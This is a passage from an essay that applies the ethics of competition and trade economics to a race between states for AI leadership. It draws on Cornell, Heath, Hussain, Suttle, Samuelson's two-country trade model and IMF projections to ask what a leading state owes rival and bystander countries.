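But the schoolmasters of Gloucester had not agreed to any such thing, and they still had no claim. Cornell points out that people can't enter and leave a market as freely as a poker game, because they have to earn a living there.

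People can expect to be treated a certain way without consenting to it. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), the philosopher Joseph Heath reports Arthur Applbaum's example of a used-car buyer who expects the dealer to lie about the car's defects. The dealer still has no right to lie, particularly if the buyer's other options are poor.

Consent excuses the winner of a race between states only if the losers entered freely, with a tolerable alternative and some idea of the terms. Bystander countries never entered, so they did not consent. Some rivals may not have consented either. A government that joins an AI race because it fears that the winner will dominate it has about as much choice as the man who needs a car by Monday. And a government's decision to race does not obviously count as its citizens' consent, for the reason Pogge gave about people who had no part in the choice.

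It is still awkward for a rival to complain about something it had hoped to do itself, but that doesn't make the act acceptable. If two burglars plan to rob the same house, the slower one has poor standing to complain about the faster one's burglary, but the householder can still object to it.

### The money only changed hands

Economists distinguish two ways in which one person's activity can make another worse off. A factory that poisons a river destroys fish, so there is less in the world than before. A shop that wins customers from another shop only redirects their money. Economists call this second effect a pecuniary externality because it works through prices and sales.

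Cornell quotes an example from Richard Posner, a judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, in which petrol station A opens opposite petrol station B and takes some of its revenue. B is worse off, but its loss is A's gain, so society as a whole has lost nothing. If A had blown up B's pumps instead, society would have lost the pumps. This difference gives governments a good reason to prevent bombings but allow new petrol stations to open.

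That competition moves money without destroying any gives B little reason to be satisfied, because B was not complaining on behalf of society. A pickpocket also moves money without destroying any. To explain why he wrongs his victim and A does not wrong B, we have to appeal to rights, since the victim owned the wallet but B did not own the customers.

Total wealth also doesn't show who has it. In the earlier example, the leader's firms took over the bystander's exports and left the bystander's people with 95 instead of 110. If the leader's people went from 500 to 515 and the two populations were equal, total wealth would not have changed. But 15 probably matters more to someone who has 110 than to someone who has 500. Inside one country, the government can tax A's profits and use some of the money to retrain B, but no world government exists to do this for a country that loses its exports.

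The claim that nothing is lost can also be false. Bramwell mocked people who defended building a second railway beside an existing one by saying that "only the two companies will suffer". The companies' money was part of the community's wealth, so spending it on a redundant railway was a loss to the community too. Countries that each build their own giant AI systems could waste money in the same way, though competing builders may also find improvements that a single builder would miss.

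So the leader could use Posner's argument only if the losers' losses were transfers through the market, with nothing destroyed and little duplicated. Either the worldwide total would also have to be what matters, or the winners would have to compensate the losers. Even then, the argument would cover only lost income, not the harm to a country whose defences no longer work.

### Competition benefits everyone in the long run

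Mill's reason was that people are better off when everyone is allowed to compete. Hill reasoned the same way about the children of Gloucester, whose parents could now have them taught for 12 pence. Cornell also finds this reason in Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Nagel observes that a boxing match would be pointless if each boxer looked after the other, so each has good reason to think only about winning. Gloves, rules against fouls and a ringside doctor limit the damage.

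Heath points out that competition often makes the competitors themselves worse off, contrary to the slogan that it benefits everyone. He imagines a running race for which nobody trains, so the most talented runner wins. If the less talented runners start training for three hours a day, she has to do the same, and she still wins. Everybody has given up three hours a day for the same result. Sellers who cut their prices to take each other's customers are in a similar position. Society encourages these contests because other people gain from them. Spectators see a better race, shoppers pay less, and everyone else in the economy can learn from prices which goods are scarce.

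Heath considers a competition healthy if its benefits to outsiders outweigh the competitors' losses. Both training and steroids help a runner to win, but training usually improves her health, while steroids damage it. Heath thinks that the rules, not the competitors' intentions, determine whether a competition is healthy. In 1994, soon after Hungary privatised its food industry, some manufacturers improved the colour of their paprika by adding ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead. Others had to do the same or lose sales, and the country had an epidemic of lead poisoning. If Heath is right, a government cannot make an AI race healthy by sincerely believing that it is racing for the good of humanity.

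A losing schoolmaster might agree that this gives the parents reason to be pleased, but ask why he should be. The best reply is that he pays less for flour because Hankford's millers are allowed to compete, and over a lifetime he probably gains more from other people's competitions than he loses in his own. If he doesn't, the reply has to be that the benefits to others justify his loss. Applbaum describes competition in roughly those terms, as a real harm that the benefits of the whole practice can outweigh. Heath mostly agrees, but admits that this is hard to defend because it treats the other competitors partly as instruments.

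A winning state could give the better reply only if the losing countries gained overall from the practice of racing, perhaps through cheaper medicines and software. Otherwise it would have to show that outsiders gained more than the losers lost. In either case, something would have to prevent the race from turning out as the paprika case did. Heath's clearest example of a race to the bottom is an arms race, so the winning state would also need to show that its race was not mainly an arms race.

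### Wronged without a right

Cornell agrees that someone who makes a better mousetrap wrongs nobody. But he denies that this is because the losers had no right to what they lost, since he thinks losers can be wronged even without such a right.

His main example is a Florida case from the 1970s, *Azar v. Lehigh*. The Lehigh Corporation sold property by paying for potential buyers to come and stay. Leroy Azar, a former employee, spotted its customers in the street by their big envelopes of sales literature. He followed them, persuaded them to cancel their contracts and sold them property himself. Federal law let the customers cancel within three days of signing, so Lehigh had no right to keep them. It also had no general right that nobody should talk them out of buying, since a consumer advocate could have done so lawfully. The court still held Azar liable, and Lehigh surely had reason to resent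 him.

Cornell defends two claims about such cases. One, the standing claim, is that a competitor who loses business to illicit tactics has a personal complaint, beyond any complaint a member of the public might have. For example, Coca-Cola sold a juice with "Pomegranate Blueberry" on the label that was 99.4% apple and grape. POM Wonderful, which sold real pomegranate juice, sued in its own name, even though rules against misleading labels exist largely for shoppers.

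Cornell argues that damages in these cases depend on what the competitor lost, not on what the public lost. This is his answer to sceptics who say that the law lets competitors sue only because they are inexpensive and energetic enforcers. He contrasts these cases with suits over fraud against the government, in which a private person does act for the public and receives a share of what the government recovers.

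Cornell's independence claim is that no prior right of the competitor explains its complaint. My right to my house explains why a burglar wrongs me and not my neighbour, and it also determines who may come in on an ordinary day. Cornell finds no similar right behind POM's complaint about Coca-Cola's dishonest label. POM did not own its customers, since it could not have objected if Coca-Cola had won them with real pomegranate juice. A right that its competitors obey the rules doesn't seem to explain the complaint either, because Coca-Cola would then have wronged POM even if the dishonest label had backfired and sent shoppers to POM, which is hard to believe. A right that everybody contribute fairly to the market would belong to every business in the country, so it can't explain why POM has a complaint that a burger chain lacks.

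Cornell concludes that a competitor is wronged only when someone else causes their loss through conduct at odds with the social value of the competition. He compares this with public nuisance, a legal category in which someone offends against the whole community but only a person who suffers a special kind of harm can sue for damages.

A defender of rights could answer that POM had a right not to lose business through deception. Cornell calls that a placeholder, because it renames the wrong without explaining it. He seems right, but he has trouble saying where complaints stop. If POM's workers lose pay and take fewer shirts to the dry cleaner, has Coca-Cola wronged the dry cleaner? Cornell would limit complaints by asking what actually caused the loss and what courts can practically handle. Those limits might not exclude many complaints between states, because trade connects almost every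 country to every other.

His view would matter a good deal in a technology race. Suppose one country gets ahead in AI by skipping safety tests that protect people everywhere, while a rival runs the tests and loses. The rival had no right to first place, and nobody designed the tests for its benefit, but it could still have a complaint of its own, like POM's. If the rival had skipped the tests too, the leader could raise that in its defence, just as the court let Coca-Cola argue that POM's advertising was also misleading. But all this applies only if public norms bind states as labelling rules bind juice companies. A leader that wanted to clear itself would have to show that it had followed those norms.

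Cornell also moves the burden of justification onto the competitor. For Dworkin, a swimmer may go as fast as he likes until someone shows that he has left his lane. Cornell thinks that people generally have to answer for the harm they do, and that competitors are exempt only while they take part in a competition worth having. If a race between states is not worth having, the leader would have to answer for the bystander's lost 15 even if it never stole, lied or otherwise left its lane.

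## Is a race between states like a market or a scientific contest?

A government that wins a technology race will want to compare itself to a company that outsold its competitors or a laboratory that published first. People forgive companies and laboratories for beating each other partly because those contests have enforced rules that apply to everyone, let people stay out or at least leave, benefit outsiders, limit the winner's prize, and let the losers try again. A race for AI between states has some of these features, but which ones depends on how the leader got ahead and what it can do once ahead.

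### Getting scooped

In science, the priority rule gives credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. Newton and Leibniz fought over the credit for calculus. Under this rule, scientists earn credit by giving their results away. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1957 that the only property right a scientist keeps in a discovery is other people's recognition that she made it.

Scientists say they have been "scooped" when another team publishes first, and the conventional wisdom is that the winner takes nearly everything. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested this with records from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. The field suits this test because two teams working out the shape of the same protein are answering the same question, usually by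 the same method, and there is one right answer. Journals make authors deposit their structures before publication, and the archive keeps each structure hidden until the paper comes out, usually for two to six months.

Hill and Stein looked for races in which two teams worked on the same or a very similar protein and the slower team deposited its structure before the faster team's became public. The slower team had therefore finished without seeing the other's work, and would probably have got the credit if the faster team had not existed. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. In one, a team at Leiden University collected its data on an enzyme seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden did and published in *Science*, while Leiden published in a less prestigious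 journal. Over five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's 39.

On average, papers that lost the race received 21% fewer citations than the winners, or about 44% of the pair's total. Scooped projects were only 2.6% less likely to be published, but nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Scooped scientists also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and scooped novices 34% fewer. If better teams won more often, these figures would exaggerate the penalty, but Hill and Stein found the outcomes very hard to predict. Fame seems to have mattered about as much as speed. An obscure laboratory that scooped a famous one got only 46% of the pair's citations.

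The losers also get the winner's discovery. Teams that lost after running their experiments but before depositing a structure often used the winner's structure to help work out their own, then studied what the protein does. Even a structure that never appears in a journal becomes public after a year.

An AI leader has no such obligation to publish, and it has little reason to explain how its systems work because it profits by selling them or keeping them from opponents. Competitors may find out anyway, as DeepSeek did. Second place is also worth less in war than in science, where a paper with 79% of the winner's citations is a success. An air force that is 79% as good as its opponent's may lose the war. A winning laboratory also can't use its discovery to stop the loser from doing its next experiment.

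Scientists, like racing governments, are afraid of losing. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how being scooped would affect them. On average, they expected to lose 59% of their citations, nearly three times the real penalty. They put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months faster and did significantly worse work. If biologists can misjudge their own field this badly, politicians may be exaggerating the harm of coming second in AI. But politicians have much less evidence to go on, and underestimating the danger could have worse consequences for them than lost citations.

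### Lanes and punches

Markets may be a closer comparison than scientific contests, because they do not make the winner publish its methods. But firms compete in different ways. The political theorists Agmon and Bagg divide competition into two kinds, following Agmon's *Two Concepts of Competition* (2022). In parallel competition, each side improves its own performance without interfering with the others, like sprinters in their lanes. In friction competition, the sides compete by interfering with each other. A boxer has to hit his opponent, and a defence lawyer has to attack the prosecution's case, because cross-examination helps the court find out what happened.

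In the usual argument for markets, firms compete in parallel by trying to make better and cheaper things, and their customers benefit. Dworkin's swimmers also compete in parallel, so his defence of the winner covers only parallel methods.

Agmon and Bagg write about firms and courts, but governments in an AI race can also use both parallel and friction methods. One test is whether a method would be worth using if the rival did not exist. Research is parallel because a government with no rival would still want better medical diagnosis. Building data centres at home is parallel too. Sabotaging a foreign data centre is friction because it would be pointless without a rival to hold back. Controls on the export of advanced chips are also friction, to the extent that they are meant to slow a rival down.

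Recruitment is less clear. A laboratory that hires a star researcher from abroad would want her work even if she had been unemployed, but her old laboratory still loses her. Firms routinely compete for staff this way, and the old laboratory can bid to keep her. Hiring becomes friction if the new employer mainly wants to keep her away from the old one. Espionage doesn't fit either kind very well. A spy who copies a rival's model plainly goes beyond running his own race, but the rival's model works as well as before.

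Friction between competitors is not always a foul. A boxer can't complain that his opponent hit him, because he agreed to the rules, a referee can stop the fight, and the organisers matched him with someone of about his own weight. States share some rules, including a ban on attacking each other and trade rules about subsidies and dumping (selling abroad below cost or below the price at home), but they have no referee who could stop a fight over AI. Nearly every government spies and also punishes the foreign spies it catches, which suggests that governments have not agreed on what counts as a foul.

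Agmon and Bagg think it is important that competitors have similar power. They argue that regulators cannot keep interference out of real markets, because firms will always be tempted by tactics such as predatory pricing and lobbying for favourable rules. They therefore want regulators to prevent any firm from becoming so powerful that its interference does serious damage. Firms without outsized power have less reason to interfere, and when they do, their competitors can respond in kind.

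By the same reasoning, friction is more dangerous when it comes from a clear leader than when it comes from one of several equals. A rival that supplies some mineral the leader needs can answer a ban on chips with a ban of its own. Most bystander countries have nothing comparable to withhold. (Equality between states is not entirely reassuring either, since two nuclear powers that respond in kind can do each other terrible damage. This is less of a worry with supermarkets.)

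### What a winner may do next

Competition law has dealt with badly matched competitors for more than a century, and one well-known American statement on the subject favours the winner. In 1945 Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) had broken the law by controlling over 90% of the country's supply of new aluminium. He accepted that a firm might end up alone in its market through skill, foresight and industry, and wrote that the successful competitor, having been urged to compete, "must not be turned upon when he wins."

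Alcoa lost the case, so a leader that quotes this should take the rest of the opinion into account. Hand found that the company had kept adding capacity ahead of demand, so that any newcomer faced a large company already equipped to supply the market. He did not think it had just happened to outlast everyone else. Hand thought building factories could shut others out very effectively, even though it looks like parallel competition because Alcoa did not touch anyone else's factory. Later American courts have been more relaxed about dominant firms that expand.

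European competition law places stricter limits on a firm that has already won its market. In 1983 the European Court of Justice ruled on discounts that Michelin's Dutch subsidiary gave to tyre dealers who met sales targets. Michelin dominated the Dutch market in replacement tyres for lorries and buses, and the targets put pressure on dealers to keep buying from it. The court held that dominance was not an offence in itself, but that a dominant firm, whatever the reasons for its dominance, had a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. This meant that some discounts open to a small tyre company were illegal for Michelin.

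By this standard, a leader that got ahead blamelessly must still be careful how it uses its lead. Suppose its firms supply most of the world's advanced AI and charge governments less if they promise to buy from nobody else. Competitors would then struggle to find customers, as Mogul did against the other shipowners' rebates. The same offer from a newcomer would do little damage.

The idea transfers less well to weapons. Competition law protects competition because customers benefit from it, but nobody thinks the nuclear powers have a special responsibility to let other states acquire nuclear weapons. If an AI race is as dangerous as Rendall and colleagues fear, other countries may prefer that the leader help end it. They could still draw on the Michelin judgment for the more general point that a leader can acquire duties it did not have when it was one competitor among several.

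A continuing contest also gives the losers another chance. A car maker that loses customers this year can bring out a better car next year. If leads in AI are short, as Arbel and Tokson expect, a country that falls behind can also try again. It would lose that chance if the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. Winning an ordinary market doesn't give a company that kind of power, because even a monopolist is subject to a government.

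### Countries that cannot leave

Countries that never entered the race still have to live with the result. Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, calls an institution "substantially engulfing" if its rules determine who gets important goods that everyone has reason to want, and if nobody expects its members to be free to leave when they like. A labour market in which people need a job to get health insurance meets both conditions, while a casual game of tennis meets neither.

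Hussain's main example is a physics department with two junior professors. At first, each will get a permanent post if her work is good enough. Then the department merges the two posts, so only the one with the better work can stay. Each still has a 50% chance, and the judging is fair. But every paper one publishes now makes the other more likely to fail, so each has a powerful reason to disregard what happens to her colleague. Hussain thinks the department mistreats them by setting them against each other, even if they remain good friends.

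He also denies that scarcity alone forces people into such contests. If two patients need the only available kidney, a hospital could hold a lottery or make them play tennis for it. Only the tennis match gives either patient a reason to defeat the other. Countries have even more choice with AI, because they can share much of what they want from it, as Babic and Wong pointed out. Military strength is an exception, but governments need not make access to a cancer test depend on the same race. An agreement that gave access to every country meeting certain safety standards would resemble the department's first arrangement.

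The AI race seems to have both features of a substantially engulfing contest. It affects people's income and their safety from attack, and no country can escape its effects. Still, Hussain is writing about institutions whose rules members must follow, and a race that nobody designed is hardly one of those. He also relies on the solidarity that fellow citizens owe one another. He mentions the community of nations as another association that people don't choose to join, but few Norwegians think they must treat Bolivia's setbacks rather like their own. Althorpe (2025), in *Community through market competition*, argues that even within a country the tension between markets and community can be overcome, because markets are linked to meeting people's needs. That argument supports a laboratory racing to cure a disease more than a government racing for dominance.

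Drissen and Engelen, in *Putting yourself on the line* (2024), build on Hussain's idea but do not rely on solidarity alone. They argue that substantially engulfing contests predictably do three kinds of harm, even when they are fair. First, competitors suffer stress, and losers often feel ashamed. Second, competitors spend time and money they could have used for something else. Third, they become estranged from one another, as Hussain's physicists might. To illustrate the second harm, Drissen and Engelen cite a study of Australian medical research grants in 2012. The 3,727 applicants spent a total of 550 working years on their proposals, and only about a fifth of them succeeded, so roughly 400 years of work went to waste.

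These harms fall mainly on countries that race. A bystander has not spent heavily on trying to win and has no reason to be ashamed. Its loss of exports is also not the kind of harm Drissen and Engelen mean. They say that going without a scarce good is not what makes competition distinctively harmful, since a lottery would also leave some people without it.

Their account still helps work out what others owe a bystander, because they hold that a contest needs a stronger justification when its stakes are higher and its scope is wider. An AI race has very high stakes and a wide scope, since the same systems affect trade, science and war.

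A society can lower the stakes of its contests, for example by paying generous unemployment benefits, which make failing to get a job less of a disaster. Drissen and Engelen make this point against Christoph Lütge, who thinks that a competitive society compensates its losers by giving them plenty of chances to win the next contest. They argue that competition works as well as it does partly because non-competitive arrangements support the losers. Countries have no similar entitlement to support when foreigners invent something. Foreign aid is perhaps the closest equivalent, but donors can stop it when they like.

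Anyone who defends the AI race by comparing it to a labour market should therefore accept something like a safety net. At a minimum, it would return bystanders to where they would have been without the race. In the earlier example, that means raising the bystander's income from 95 to 110, which the leader could provide as money or as access to its systems. Rivals have a weaker claim because they gambled. However, their schoolchildren had no part in that gamble, and a decent welfare state does not turn away people whose employers took foolish risks. A rival might also have a claim if the leader used friction. Drissen and Engelen quote Agmon's suggestion that friction competition may bring an additional duty of care to keep the harm to competitors under control.

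An AI race places burdens on bystander countries, so they can reasonably ask for a safety net and ask what they get in return. Many harmless contests offer outsiders neither. *The puzzle of competitive fairness* (Suttle 2022) challenges Heath's account of healthy competition with the example of two mediocre middle-aged tennis players on an empty court, whose game benefits nobody else. Their game needs no safety net because it places no burden on outsiders. Bystanders to an AI race might gain a great deal, as the one that bought AI and reached 130 did, but that depends on whether the leader is willing to sell.

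### Power over the terms

Suttle asks what people mean when they call competition between businesses unfair. One familiar complaint is that American subsidies let cotton farmers sell cheaply on world markets, so unsubsidised growers in poorer countries lose revenue. Another is that British breweries sign exclusive deals with pubs, which keep small brewers' beer out. By contrast, when British drivers in the 1970s switched from British Leyland's unreliable cars to better imports, the company had reason to be unhappy but no reason to call the competition unfair.

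He considers several explanations of the difference and rejects them. Shared custom can't explain it, because people make these complaints against foreign competitors whose customs are quite different. Economic efficiency can't explain it either, because a country that imports subsidised goods gets them cheaply and is better off overall, yet its producers still complain on their own behalf. The idea of a fair sporting contest doesn't help much, because winning a running race just consists in running fastest, while we can't tell from the idea of a market which advantages ought to count.

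Suttle thinks the best explanation is protection from arbitrary power. An actor has arbitrary power when it can interfere with others at its own discretion, they cannot counter it, and no institution makes it take their interests into account. Nobody has much of this power in a competitive market. One baker may take a customer from another today and lose one tomorrow, and neither sets the price of bread. But if one firm can set prices by itself, smaller firms have to avoid provoking it, even if it never acts against them.

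States often have such power over foreigners. Elections and courts restrain what a government does to its own citizens, but people abroad cannot vote it out. Suttle mentions three possible remedies: giving the affected foreigners some political representation, relying on their own governments to retaliate, and using international institutions to restrain states. If one state had a large lead in AI, much weaker countries could not retaliate effectively. Representation for foreigners hardly exists, and a state strong enough to ignore other states could probably ignore international institutions too.

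Suttle would restrain only measures that focus on particular people, industries or activities, not those that affect them incidentally. If every policy with effects abroad were an abuse of power, he reasons, governments could do almost nothing. So a translator in a bystander country has no complaint of this kind if she loses work because foreign AI has improved. She might have one if the leading state had subsidised AI translation in order to drive her country's firms out of business.

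This line leaves out a lot of hardship, since the translator loses the same income in both cases. It also gives governments a reason to be vague about their aims. But a government that has made global dominance its official goal may have trouble presenting other countries' losses as accidental.

Suttle himself is unsure how much his explanation establishes. Even if arbitrary power is what makes competition unfair, unfair competition is only one source of such power, and perhaps not the most pressing one. Employers can also have it over their workers, and rich countries over poor ones. Someone who objects to arbitrary power may therefore have reason to allow some interference with competitors, and Suttle thinks the economic advancement of poorer countries could justify it. He also accepts that people may have to tolerate some arbitrary power to improve efficiency or reduce poverty.

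Both sides could use these concessions in an AI race. A poor bystander would have a better excuse than the leader for protecting its AI firms with tariffs. But the leader could argue that its systems make poor people abroad so much richer that they should tolerate its power. A bystander at 130 might well accept that bargain, although it would want to know what happens if the leader changes its mind.

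If Suttle is right, the comparison with markets is a defense of the leader only while other countries can refuse its terms or respond to them. British Leyland's competitors won customers by making better cars. A leader that can decide alone whether another country's hospitals keep running has gained much more than customers, even if it also won by making a better product.

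## Can a leader's progress make other countries poorer?

Suppose the AI leader's income rises from 500 to 800 per person in ten years, while the bystander in the earlier example buys AI and goes from 100 to 130. The bystander has fallen further behind, but the race has made it poorer only if it ends up below 110. AI could widen the gap between countries whether or not the race makes the bystander poorer, but a bystander that reaches 130 has suffered no economic loss, unless falling behind is a loss in itself.

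### Why other countries might gain

Inventors have usually kept very little of the value of their inventions. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American businesses captured only about 2.2% of the value of technological advances between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to their customers. If AI follows the same pattern, a bystander country's hospitals and factories will get most of the benefit of the AI they use, even if all the profits go to the leader's firms. But Nordhaus studied only the United States, so his figure doesn't show how much of the benefit reached foreigners.

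AI itself has been getting cheaper quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than eighteen months later it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists other estimates, which range from about threefold a year on one mathematics competition to 1,000-fold for certain levels of performance. Even at the threefold rate, the same service would become about a hundred times cheaper in just over four years.

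Buyers can also choose between suppliers. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes Sunflower, a Ugandan language model built on Qwen 3 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developer used Google's Gemma for newer work because Gemma needs less computing power and can learn to handle speech. Qwen 3 and Gemma are both open-weight models, meaning their makers publish the trained systems and anyone can run them without paying a fee for each use. The developer still pays for computers and electricity, but it doesn't owe Alibaba or Google a share of its revenue.

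Cheap AI is good for people who buy a service and bad for people who sell the same service. If an AI system can answer customers' calls for almost nothing, a bank in Nairobi will save money, but a call centre in Manila that used to answer such calls will lose business. Whether a whole country gains from falling prices therefore depends on what it buys and what it sells.

### Samuelson's example

In 2004 the Nobel laureate Paul Samuelson challenged the view, held by many prominent economists, that outsourcing might cost some Americans their jobs but was bound to make the country as a whole richer. *An Elder Challenges Outsourcing's Orthodoxy* (Lohr, 2004) identified his targets as Alan Greenspan, Gregory Mankiw and Jagdish Bhagwati. Samuelson agreed with them that a country is richer with trade than without it, but he denied that progress abroad always makes trade more valuable to that country.

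Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, proved the point with a model of two countries and two goods, which he numbers and this report calls software and shirts. America has 100 workers and China has 1,000. An American worker can make 2 units of software or half a shirt. A Chinese worker can make a twentieth of a unit of software or a fifth of a shirt. People in both countries spend half their income on each good, so Samuelson measures a country's income by multiplying the quantities of the two goods it consumes and taking the square root.

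Without trade, each country puts half its workers on each good. America makes 100 units of software and 25 shirts. The square root of 100 × 25 is 50, or 0.5 per person. China makes 25 units of software and 100 shirts, which also comes to 50, but only 0.05 per person.

Then they trade. Americans are 40 times better at making software but only two and a half times better at making shirts, so America makes only software and China makes only shirts. America produces 200 units of software and China produces 200 shirts. One shirt exchanges for one unit of software, and each country ends up with 100 of both. Income doubles to 1.0 per person in America and 0.1 in China.

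Suppose Chinese workers now become four times as productive at making shirts. China makes 800 shirts, and the price of a shirt falls to a quarter of a unit of software. Americans trade half their software for 400 shirts, and their income doubles again, to 2.0, although they have invented nothing. China's income doubles too, and this is the case the optimistic economists had in mind.

But suppose Chinese workers become sixteen times as good at writing software instead. A worker in either country can now write four units of software in the time it takes to make one shirt. Neither country can get a better deal abroad than at home, so trade stops. America goes back to making both goods, and its income falls from 1.0 to 0.5. China's rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

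America loses because its terms of trade worsen, meaning it can import less for a given amount of exports. The Chinese used to be so bad at writing software that they would trade a whole shirt for one unit of American software. Once they are good at it, they will trade only a quarter of a shirt.

In Samuelson's example the poorer country makes the progress, but an AI leader will probably be rich. We can reverse the example by starting again from free trade and supposing that AI makes American workers sixteen times as good at producing shirts. Each can now make 8 shirts or 2 units of software, so Americans give up four shirts for each unit of software they make, as the Chinese always have. Trade therefore stops again. American income rises to 2.0, and Chinese income falls back to 0.05.

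| Situation | American income per person | Chinese income per person |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| China improves at shirts, which it exports | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| China improves at software, which America exports | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| America improves at shirts, which China exports | 2.0 | 0.05 |

So a country can lose half its income because of progress elsewhere, even though its own productivity hasn't fallen. The outcome depends on whether the other country gets better at making what it already exports or what it used to import.

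The example is extreme, as Samuelson admitted, because progress rarely stops two countries from trading altogether. He worked out a milder case with a third good, which both countries make in equal amounts at first. Chinese workers become twice as productive at making it, so American producers stop making it and switch to what America does best. This time trade increases. World income rises by about 19%, but America's share of it falls from a half to a third, which leaves America 20.6% poorer.

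Samuelson also assumed that nothing else changes. In practice, countries keep improving their own technology, so such a loss may appear only as slower growth. He pointed out that America's share of world output had fallen from almost half in 1945 to perhaps a fifth or a quarter, without America becoming poorer. He thought competition from countries that had learned to make American goods had arguably slowed American growth, and compared it to a headwind that slows the leading rider in a bicycle race. Slower growth leaves a country poorer than it would have been, but a statistics office would not record a loss because income still rose.

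### How far a country can fall

In Samuelson's examples, neither country ends up poorer than it would be without trade, because a country can always stop trading and make everything itself with the technology it already had. In the milder case, his figures imply that America's total income would be 33.3 without trade. With trade, it was 52.9 before the Chinese improvement and 42.0 afterwards, so America lost about half of what it had gained from trade.

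Without a race, the bystander would have reached 110, including its earnings from exports. At 95 it is therefore worse off, even if cutting itself off from the world would leave it at 70. An AI leader might conclude that it has only withheld a benefit, because the bystander has lost only part of its large gains from trade with the leader and still has everything it could produce by itself. But that conclusion ignores the export earnings the bystander would have had without a race.

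The defence that a leader only withholds benefits is more plausible when the leader was the customer. If an American insurer replaces a call centre in Manila with American software, the call centre loses income, but the insurer has only stopped buying something it was always free to stop buying. If the software company also wins over the call centre's Australian customers, the leader's firms have taken business that customers in another country would otherwise have given the call centre. Both cases are ordinary competition, and neither is necessarily wrong, but the defence covers only the loss of the American customers.

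The limit on losses also applies only to a country as a whole, so individual workers can lose more. Samuelson's model treats a country's workers as alike, which he called his most important omission. He thought perhaps a third of Americans lacked the education or energy for skilled professional jobs. These workers had earned high wages partly because they worked with American capital and know-how, which foreigners could not easily get. When capital and know-how spread abroad, their wages came under much the same pressure as mass immigration would have caused. Such a worker can end up earning less than if her country didn't trade at all, even while the country as a whole gains from trade.

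A country can also fall below its old no-trade income if it loses capital or workers. Samuelson assumed that both stay in their home country. But if an AI leader attracts a bystander's savings and engineers, the bystander can produce less for itself than before.

Samuelson did not think this justified tariffs. He warned that a democracy that tries to protect itself often does itself more damage, partly because lobbyists end up writing the tariffs. In the two-good example, a tariff would also be useless, because taxing imports cannot make the Chinese sell shirts to America at the old low price again.

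### What AI adds

Samuelson mentioned that his New York bank used to employ school-leavers in South Dakota to answer calls about his credit card. By 2004 people in Bombay were answering those calls, for less than the South Dakotans had earned but far more than their uncles and aunts had. AI can now answer such calls, so Bombay may lose the work just as South Dakota did.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, fear that AI could reverse much of what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy over the past half century. Many of these countries sell cheap labour or natural resources, and AI tends to reduce the need for both. It also tends to create markets in which the winner takes almost everything, which favours rich countries because they are more likely to have the winners. If such markets form,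 AI firms may keep much more than the 2.2% of the value of innovations that Nordhaus found innovators keep.

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, modelled a rich region and a poor one, with income per person 15 times higher in the rich one. They used "robots" to mean any new machines and software that can replace workers, and asked what would happen if robots became twice as productive in both regions. The rich region benefits more because its wages are higher, so replacing a worker saves more there. In the simplest version of the model, when robots are very good substitutes for workers, income per person in the rich region eventually rises by about 39%.

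The poor region gains in the long run too, but its output falls at first. Investors there send their savings to the rich region, where robots now earn a high return, and the poor region's stock of buildings and machinery shrinks for a long time. Wages fall in both regions, but they fall further and take longer to recover in the poor one. The investors do well because they collect interest from abroad, and this income eventually lets the poor region consume more than it produces.

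A government could avoid most of the slump by forbidding people to invest abroad, but Alonso and colleagues found that the region would then lose almost all of the long-run gain in consumption. Local investors cause the slump by seeking better returns abroad, so it is hard to blame the leader for it. However, the people whose wages fall may not be the ones who earn interest on those investments.

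Alonso and colleagues also found that the poor region could become permanently poorer when they added a second good to their model and assumed that robots replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones. The goods that unskilled workers make become cheaper, and the poor region specialises in those goods, so its exports buy fewer imports, as in Samuelson's example.

That result depends on which workers AI replaces, and the AI of 2026 seems to threaten programmers and accountants more than people who sew shirts. If the leader's accountancy gets cheaper and shirts do not, countries that export shirts can buy more accountancy for each shirt. They would gain, as the Americans did in Samuelson's example when China got better at making shirts. The countries most at risk may then be middle-income ones such as India and the Philippines, which sell office work to richer countries.

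A country can also lose income by buying AI. Suppose an insurance company in Manila pays its clerks 100 and replaces them with foreign AI that costs 30. The company or its customers save 70. If the clerks find other jobs that pay 60, the country's income rises from 100 to 130. If they find no work, it falls to 70, because 30 goes abroad and the clerks produce nothing to replace it. The government also loses the tax on the clerks' wages. It can try to tax the company's extra profit instead, but some of that profit may go abroad if the company has foreign owners.

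Skilled workers can also leave for the leading country. An engineer who moves from Lagos to California will probably earn far more, so the move doesn't harm her. But Nigeria paid for much of her education and won't collect her taxes, and the students she would have trained have to find another teacher.

### What economists project

The most detailed estimates come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimated each region's productivity gain from the share of its jobs that AI is likely to affect and an index of how well prepared it is to use AI, based on factors such as internet access, skills and regulation. They then put these gains into the IMF's model of the world economy. Because economists disagree so much about AI, they ran the model twice. In one run AI raises American productivity by 4.3% over ten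 years, and in the other by 1.5%.

| Region | GDP gain after ten years, larger AI effect | GDP gain after ten years, smaller AI effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
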